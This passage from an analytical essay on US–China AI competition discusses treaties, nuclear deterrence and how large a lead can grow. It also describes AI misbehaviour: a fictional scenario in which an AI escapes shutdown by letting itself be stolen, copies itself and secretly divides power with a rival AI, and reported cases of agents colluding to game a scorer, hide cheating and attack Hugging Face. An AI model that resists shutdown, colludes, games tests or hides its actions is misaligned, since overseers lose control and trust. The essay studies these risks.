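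Kokotajlo replies that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, could turn on the country that built it or help its president become a dictator. Many Americans would therefore gain from a deal even if their country gave up its lead. The people running the leading AI companies might not, and the AI Futures Project expects them to oppose a deal strongly. A government could also be better off stopping and still be unable to trust its rival to stop.

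In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a bigger lead than it has now in AI, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic energy, beginning with uranium mining. The authority would inspect everyone else, and no great power could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. But the United States would dispose of its bombs only after these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposal that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

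Supporters of Plan A expect China to welcome a deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would help it. The Soviet Union was behind too, but it was already working on an atomic bomb and would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs. China might see an American offer the same way if limits came before equality. Plan A tries to avoid this by opening both countries to inspection at once and putting both countries' new data centres at risk. But Kyle Corbitt, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres placed in their country because it was an easy target for the United States.

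MIRI's treaty avoids the dispute over the veto by giving one to both countries, which also lets either one block needed changes to the rules. The treaty's director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Either government could therefore let the limits fall behind algorithmic progress by withholding approval. Plan A is less definite. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see each other's computing but gives no procedures for making decisions.

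Baruch's authority would also have been a shared project, since it would have run the dangerous facilities itself. For AI, Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. A shared project would remove the temptation to deceive a rival's inspectors about work within the project, but its members would still have to decide who instructs the AI. They would also have to watch for secret national projects, which are easier to start with copied software than with stolen uranium.

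Supporters of an enforced agreement do not expect governments to sign one soon. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if it did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and propose building up to their treaty in stages. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers borrow heavily from American progress, so he expects US regulation to slow them down too.

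The US think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes an even smaller first step, in which the two sides would compare their understanding of the risks and their methods for reducing them. It would leave red lines until they had built some trust. Scher and colleagues warn that with each year of delay, more chips end up in more places and governments have more reason to build secret data centres.

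## The view that AI systems, not states, would end up in control

Treaties, threats of sabotage and races for dominance all assume that each government can direct its own AI. Some researchers expect governments to lose that ability. If they are right, it matters much less whether the United States or China leads, because neither would control its AI.

AI systems could end up in control in three ways. One state might rush and build misaligned AI that it could not stop. Two rival states' AI systems might strike a bargain without their principals' knowledge. Or competition might push both governments to hand over more and more decisions until people no longer controlled events. Better alignment would help against the first two, but it might not prevent a gradual handover, because every system involved could be doing what its principal asked.

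### Building misaligned AI in a hurry

Developers cannot directly specify an AI's goals. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward behaviour that looks right. Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently once it is in use. Tests cannot rule this out, because the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

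A race leaves less time and money for solving these problems, and it also affects what developers try to build. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, and Rendall and colleagues expect states that don't put power first to lose influence to those that do. The strongest systems would then probably come from states trying to extend their influence abroad. If such a system were misaligned, it would already be good at gaining power.

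Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI that seeks power may not get it. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

### Handing over decisions one at a time

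People could also lose control without any laboratory making a mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society. Present trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

Military rivalry gives states a strong incentive to hand decisions to AI. If one army lets AI plan its operations and becomes faster, the other has to do the same or fall behind. Faster armed forces also leave less time to think in a crisis, which strengthens the case for letting AI decide. Rendall and colleagues fear that states could even let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions,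 and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to automate them.

Either state could take a decision back from its AI, but it would then be slower than its rival. Both governments might prefer human control and still be unwilling to restore it first. Their citizens might have little say if AI had replaced them as workers, police and soldiers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, because a slow process gives people time to notice and object, and accidents or a public backlash could interrupt it. Still, delegation to AI can happen quickly where competition is strong, as it has in Anthropic's research. The company can presumably reverse this, but it would become somewhat less competitive. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention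 would require international coordination, which rival governments find especially difficult.

### A bargain between American and Chinese AI

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, is a fictional scenario in which AI systems negotiate for themselves. In the scenario, three American companies are within about a month of each other, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind.

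DeepCent catches up by stealing an American model and developing it into Deep-1, which is misaligned and soon runs most of the company's research. The leading American system, Agent-4, is also misaligned. It expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1 and Agent-4 agree to work together, and with Agent-4's help Deep-1 becomes the much more capable Deep-2.

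A whistleblower then reveals evidence against Agent-4. The US president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival American company's model, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the government decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders its shutdown. Agent-4 responds by making copies of itself available worldwide and offering its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. The United States offers other countries 15 percent of its AI computing power if they accept inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. As tensions rise, many governments let it control the targeting of their drones and missiles.

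The crisis comes in December 2027, when Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They therefore offer a deal to Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States. Deep-2 would get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 would get 25 percent, and Elara-3 would look after the other 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would give up any claim to Earth.

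Governments know the deal mainly as an arms control treaty. They ban AI development and shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months. Meanwhile, factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that the three systems have designed to enforce the treaty and, secretly, the division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and the Americans accept the bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the treaty. In later decades, the Chinese government falls and countries join a US-led world government, so Beijing loses everything in a bargain that its own AI negotiated.

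The author explains some of these steps. Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because each would probably end up powerless against the United States alone, and neither can seize power without the other. Elara-3 does not depend on them in the same way and might soon be strong enough to defeat them both, so the three need an enforcer. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get more than their strength alone would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

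Other steps are assumptions. The author kept the very fast AI progress of *AI 2027* but made alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent. The most important assumption is that one of the leading systems is loyal, and the author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project's team. The scenario also assumes that the three systems succeed in building their private agreement into Consensus-1, though they are not entirely sure they have.

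The author finds it hard to predict whether such a deal would hold or collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that version was easier to model. Kokotajlo, the project's leader, calls the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" but says similar things often happen in the project's war games. The scenario is useful for understanding what a bargain between AI systems would require, but it gives little indication of how likely one is.

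### Why AI and people might fail to reach a deal

Most conflicts of interest never lead to war, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks whether the same incentive would keep the peace between people and AI. Goldstein considers AI that has goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and has roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain.

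Goldstein uses a standard model in which two sides divide a pot worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If side A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the pot. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both are better off with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

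Such a deal is impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance and people think they have a 70 percent chance, AI expects 0.64 from war and people expect 0.56. No split of a pot worth 1 can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks large disagreements are likely because benchmarks are a poor guide to strength in war, there has never been a war between people and AI, and many people assume that AI will always be docile.

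A deal may also fail because AI is growing stronger. Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of winning today and will have a 90 percent chance in a few years. People can expect 0.56 if they fight now. If they wait, AI could demand at least 0.72, leaving them no more than 0.28. AI could promise to ask for less, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Goldstein sees the same commitment problem in any agreement about an off switch, because AI that accepted the switch would become weaker and so less able to defend its share of the bargain.

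A war between people and AI systems might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or refrained from using nuclear weapons because each side expected the other to do the same. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in return.

To make war between people and AI less likely, Goldstein recommends measuring AI's capabilities better, capping their growth, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic politics. Rivalry between states works against the first two measures, because a government that fears another will want to keep its AI's abilities secret and increase them as fast as it can. In Goldstein's model, both choices make war more likely.

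The model also gives reason to doubt the split of space in the AI Futures scenario. Suppose the American side has a 90 percent chance of beating Agent-4 and Deep-2. The Americans should then settle for a quarter of space only if war would destroy more than 72 percent of what was at stake. The deal makes more sense if they would give up most of space to avoid even a small risk of losing Earth, which is roughly how the scenario explains it.

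### Whether misaligned systems would unite against people

The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people would fail to play AI systems with different goals off against each other, for example by making one supervise another. The essay's reasoning is that AI systems could negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people. Whenever people offered one system a deal, the others would have time to make a better offer, and they would have more to give.

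The essay compares people to a tribe caught between two colonial powers. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, and a clever member of the tribe tries to exploit this. But the powers meet constantly and understand each other well, so they soon see through the scheme and make a deal at the tribe's expense.

The argument has two more technical versions. In one, superintelligent systems reason so similarly that each can predict what the others will do, and they cooperate without communicating. In the other, they inspect each other's code and build a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, much like Consensus-1. People could not join such an agreement because they would not know how to specify their own values or check that the successor shared them.

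A commenter replies that misaligned systems would be each other's rivals too. Systems partly aligned with humanity would have a natural reason to work together, like the Allies in the Second World War. The others might form an opposing coalition, but would probably turn on each other if they won. This reply depends on some systems caring about people, whereas the essay assumes that none do.

Goldstein's obstacles to peace could also divide the AI systems. If American AI were improving faster than Chinese AI, it could not easily promise to share power later. Each might overestimate its chances against the other. Inspecting each other's code would help only if each could be sure its rival was running the code it saw, and both governments would guard that code closely. Using AI to monitor a treaty, however, would give the two sides' systems regular opportunities to communicate.

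Colonial history is also more complicated than the essay's account. Britain and France fought each other in North America in the eighteenth century, and both had Native American allies, but settlers eventually took most of those allies' land. A conflict between misaligned AI systems might likewise give people more time without making them safe.

### What AI agents have done so far

The evidence so far comes from agents that were not working for rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, to tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they improvised in a software repository. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages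 and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the messages along with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat usually had one of these targets. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed interest in learning about the automated scorer or gaining access to it. Only 21 gave helping other agents as a reason.

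The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. They assigned each other work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, although these rules sometimes failed. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. Many also looked for ways to hide their cheating from automated checks. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Goldstein argues that AI systems could fight a war without first forming a government, and these agents coordinated a complex attack with little more than a message board.

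But the agents had little reason to oppose each other. About 95 percent were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and were all trying to pass. One researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration with other agents. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI set the dates it covered and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. One investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

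Controlled experiments show more clearly how misconduct spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. In most experiments, agents could also see their teammates' work.

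| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Starting a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| Starting a new problem after seeing no teammates' work on the last one | 32% |

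Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but where they posted warnings it reached only 12 percent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

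These results may not apply to every model or every kind of work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and about 80 percent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model included, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

Neither study shows that American and Chinese AI systems would collude. Those systems would have different training and opposing instructions, and they would not all be trying to pass the same test. No agent in either study had to betray its own principal to help a rival's AI. The findings are more relevant to what could go wrong within a single AI clan. For example, if a government used thousands of copies of a model to check each other's work, the checkers might imitate the misconduct they were supposed to report.

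## Whether a lead in AI can become decisive

Even if both governments keep control of their AI, one might get so far ahead that the other could no longer resist it. For that to happen, a lead of a few months would have to grow, and the leader would have to be able to use it against a rival with nuclear weapons.

### When a small lead grows

A toy model, which is arithmetic and not a forecast, shows what the disagreement about growth turns on. Let *A* be a state's ability in AI. The follower starts at 1 and the leader at 1.25, and each improves according to

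dA/dt = A^(1+e)

Here *e* stands for how strongly better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. If *e* is 0, both states improve by the same percentage in any period, and the leader stays 25 percent ahead. If *e* is 0.5, each doubling of a state's ability raises its percentage rate of improvement by 41 percent, so the leader pulls away. If *e* is −0.5, each doubling cuts that rate by 29 percent. That could happen if the difficulty of making new discoveries grew faster than AI's ability to make them.

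| Leader's ability divided by follower's | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 11 |
| e = 0.5, and the follower copies the leader after a delay of 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| e = 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| e = −0.5 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Without copying, the follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader. With *e* at 0.5, it needs about 0.21 units of time to reach the leader's starting level, and it is still 0.21 units behind at the end. The ratio grows because the same stretch of time brings far more progress late in the race than early. So a steady lag in months can accompany a lead that is growing, constant or shrinking.

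If that starting lag were seven months, the copying delay of 0.1 would be a little over three months. With that delay, the leader still pulls away, but more slowly. To hold the ratio at 1.25, the follower would have to cut its delay to about eleven days by t = 1.7.

The model cannot hold for long when *e* is positive. With *e* at 0.5, the leader's ability would become infinite shortly before t = 1.8, so shortages of energy, materials or new ideas must slow its growth before then. The follower could then start to catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to make itself secure.

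### What is known about the feedback

There is no agreed estimate of *e*. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into an advantage in algorithms, which amounts to predicting that *e* is positive and will rise as AI does more of the research. Many AI researchers expect something similar. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

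Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) relies on this kind of feedback, but concedes that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

Recent progress is weak evidence about *e*, because companies have been adding chips, money and staff, which could have made AI improve faster even if *e* were zero or negative. The share of research that AI carries out, which had reached 26 percent at Anthropic by August, is also weak evidence. If that 26 percent took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only about 35 percent faster. The gain would be much larger once AI did nearly everything, so evidence from partial automation could make the feedback look weaker than it would later become.

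### How far ahead the United States is

The top-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has been American since 2023. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

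Later tests found shorter gaps. A Beijing company released GLM-5.2 in June, and it roughly matched an American model from six months earlier, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest result is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares how well the two models attack simulated computer networks. They did about equally well on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

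| Chinese model | Ability | American model with a similar score | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | General | o4-mini (April 2025) | 7 to 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 |

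These lags depend on which models an analyst compares. Companies release models weeks or months apart, and two models rarely have exactly the same score, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it gives a shorter lag than comparing it with the next one below. Fitting smooth lines to both countries' results, the method scaling01 prefers, avoids this choice. No method can count models that companies have not made available for testing, so the lead inside American laboratories may be longer.

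Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese models seem tiny, and they depend heavily on how hard the test is. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same school mathematics problems, they scored 98.6 and 99.5 percent. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1 percent.

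A shorter lag in months does not always mean that the follower is catching up. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, and the leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about 145. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with publicly available weights were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. That gap was nearly as large, but it amounted to a lag of only four months. The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of models, but they suggest that much of the apparent catching up happened because the leaders were improving faster, which would also happen in the early stages of a growing lead.

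The American advantage in resources is much larger than the lag in months suggests. In May 2025 the United States had five times China's share of GPU cluster performance, by Segal's figures. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States could have about 11 times China's total computing power if Washington tightened its restrictions. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out state funding. OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came out within two weeks of each other in August 2025, and Epoch's rough estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 18 times as much computation to train.

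There are two likely reasons why Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones with much less computing power. Extra computing power may bring diminishing returns, in which case a large advantage in chips will never produce a decisive lead in AI. Or followers may make much of their progress by copying, in which case the lead could grow if the United States stopped them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects export controls and a crackdown on distillation to leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

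### Copying, theft and open weights

Distillation transfers only what the rival's model will output. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far worse than the newest American models at developing ways to exploit software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, since American companies filter requests for help with hacking in the versions they sell. But the weakness didn't last long, as Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched an American model from June only three months later.

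Some ideas spread without access to a rival's model. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power to think. The graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model.

Theft would be faster still, because a thief who took a finished model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would not have to repeat its training. Miles Brundage's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House published with RAND, lists a reported hack of OpenAI in 2023 and the reported theft of trade secrets from Google by a Chinese national. Anthropic did not claim until May 2025 to be protected against sophisticated attackers without state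 backing. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers therefore expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first.

When a company publishes a model's weights, others can get them without stealing them. AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In December it found that the gap was broadly unchanged. A state that was months ahead of its main rival would therefore be only months ahead of everyone else who could afford the chips. This could change, since Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private.

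Chips and the machines that make them are much harder to copy than AI models. According to Anthropic, China has no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which the most advanced chips require, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale. A stolen model would let China run the same AI researcher as the United States, but with a fifth or a tenth of the computing power, it could run far fewer copies. Copying would therefore do more to keep a lead small if progress depended on good ideas than if it depended on the number of AI systems at work.

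### From a lead in AI to national power

A state might turn a lead in AI into dominance by outgrowing the rest of the world, without threatening anyone. Forethought imagines economies in which AI and robots do all the work. These economies can spend their output on more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth would then keep speeding up, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought's equation for this growth is the same as the toy model with *e* equal to 1, except for a constant that sets the pace.

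Trade makes a decisive lead harder to achieve. The United States produces about 25 percent of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow that of the United States. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to avoid this. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would lift the US share to just over 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

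No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would also be expensive. Without the Dutch company ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, each country's share of world output would stay the same. A government might accept such a loss if it expected its economy to at least double every year afterwards. Threatening to stop trading could also win it better terms from its trading partners.

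Forethought is least sure whether the leading country could keep others from copying its technology. Most of the factories and workers that American AI would need are abroad. If the AI taught a German factory to build better robots, the robots and much of the knowledge would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that American companies were competing to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of democracies extending today's chip controls, but also mentions the possibility of a small group that had taken power in a coup.

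Members of such a bloc might worry that some of them would later be left behind too. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, or commitments enforced by AI, could keep the bloc together. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

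Even an overwhelming economic lead could be temporary, since the leader would eventually run out of technology to discover and others would catch up. Forethought thinks the leader could make its position permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so no rival confined to Earth could compete with a country that controlled the rest. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources, particularly if others saw what was at stake.

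All this would be harder for a company than for a country. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires machines and buildings worth $1 trillion and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To pass that, the company would have to double its holdings every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally thought this unlikely, expecting a doubling to take about a year, but now finds it more plausible for a company that has just been through an intelligence explosion in software.

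CNAS is more sceptical that a lead turns into power, even for a country that develops AGI alone. The AI would have to do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that would prove unworkable. The report, by Jacob Stokes, describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military abilities, misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects of the other four. A country could therefore lose power through its own AGI, for example if it lost control of the AI or mass unemployment divided its society.

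Stokes and Forethought agree that a lead would not become decisive by itself. They differ mainly over how much advantage a determined government could gain from one. Forethought's case depends on growth so fast that it far outweighs the usual costs and delays, and Forethought deliberately leaves out possible intervention by force from other countries.

### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

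Intervention by force is a serious possibility when the country falling behind has nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argue that how much the AI race matters depends largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Even a state with a huge lead will have to limit what it demands of a nuclear rival, unless AI undermines deterrence, in which case the leader could threaten and dominate everyone.

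Aschenbrenner expects AI to undermine nuclear deterrence. According to a summary of the claim in Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The leading state could then demand tribute or annex much of the world. The Lawfare article is less certain and allows that nuclear arsenals may withstand such an attack.

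In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues the opposite in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy the cities without winning a battle, so its safety no longer depends on the size of its army or economy. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet no one can safely invade it. To change this, Fearon says, AI would have to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop almost all of them afterwards.

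#### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to locate every missile submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads, and destroy them at nearly the same moment. AI could help greatly with the search by combining data from many sensors. But one surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. If there are 100 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each target.

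The defender can also make the search harder. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air and, if submarines can no longer hide in the oceans, move them to large lakes where enemy vessels cannot hunt them. Fearon mentions Lakes Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. He draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could combine so much uncertain data, however intelligent its software.

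Fearon's strongest point is that no one could test such an attack. An air traffic system is complicated too, but engineers can watch it run every day and correct its faults. A first strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to deceive the attacker, and would depend on thousands of steps that had never been tried together. An AI could simulate the strike, but the government would have no good way to know whether the simulation was accurate. That uncertainty should deter a cautious leader, but it is less likely to deter one who trusts AI too much, a danger that Rendall and colleagues raise about decisions made in a crisis.

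#### Missile defence

A state that could shoot down nearly every incoming warhead would not need to find all of its rival's weapons before they were launched. Fearon thinks such a defence would be even harder to achieve than a first strike, because the attacker can change its methods after seeing the defence. It can add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles and weapons in partial orbit, whose paths can change unpredictably. If the attacker chose a path at random, even a superintelligence could not predict a turn before the weapon began to make it.

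If missiles could no longer reach their targets, states could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. AI surveillance might become good enough to catch smuggled weapons too, but a government that relied on it could lose a city if it missed even one.

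#### Attacks on command systems

A cyberattack is the more worrying route because it could disable many weapons at once by preventing the order to fire from reaching them. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, says superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to overcome cyber defences and shut down an enemy's command systems. My earlier arithmetic about separate targets would not apply to such an attack, because one flaw might affect all the targets.

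Fearon proposes disconnecting these systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting the necessary radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would have to attack physically or overthrow the government before the victim restored communications. The attacker would still have to find the submarines, though cutting off their communications would give it more time to look.

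It is harder to cut people off from an AI's influence than to disconnect computers. Fearon admits he has no good answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or officers in the chain of command. He considers mind control fanciful, but blackmail is a much more ordinary threat, and an AI could use it without controlling a whole population. To be sure that no weapon would be fired, though, the AI would need to compromise enough of the right people without any of them reporting it.

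### What the countermeasures leave open

Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that a state leading in AI could ever be confident of disarming a large nuclear power. His argument is weaker on timing. He accepts that AI could improve the chances of a first strike against unchanged forces, and that how fast the target adapted would depend on its politics and organisations. The target would need years to build submarines, while an intelligence explosion might take months. The attacker would also need time to build drones, sensors and interceptors, so an attack that needed only software would have the greatest advantage in speed.

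Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Missiles that accept no further instructions after launch are safe from hackers, but nobody can call them back. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities could be found, stolen or set off by mistake. AI might therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't cancel the deterrent, because states adopt measures like these and because they fear a first strike.

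A surviving nuclear deterrent would protect a state's vital interests much better than its lesser ones. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A government will accept a very high risk to avoid being conquered, but a much lower one for a disputed island or a share of an export market. AI could therefore help the state with the lead win contests over territory that mattered less to its rival. It could also help if only one side's AI could clear intruders from its own military networks while disabling the enemy's. In general, though, Fearon expects better sensors and targeting to favour defenders, because attacking troops are exposed when they cross open ground.

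North Korea shows both the strength and the limits of his argument. Its nuclear weapons keep foreign armies out, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. But they have not made it rich or given it much say in world affairs. China could keep a perfectly secure deterrent and still end up in a similar position if the United States outgrew it a hundredfold. The United States would not have a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense, because it could not impose its will on China in matters of survival, but Chinese leaders might take little comfort in that.

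### What would settle each question

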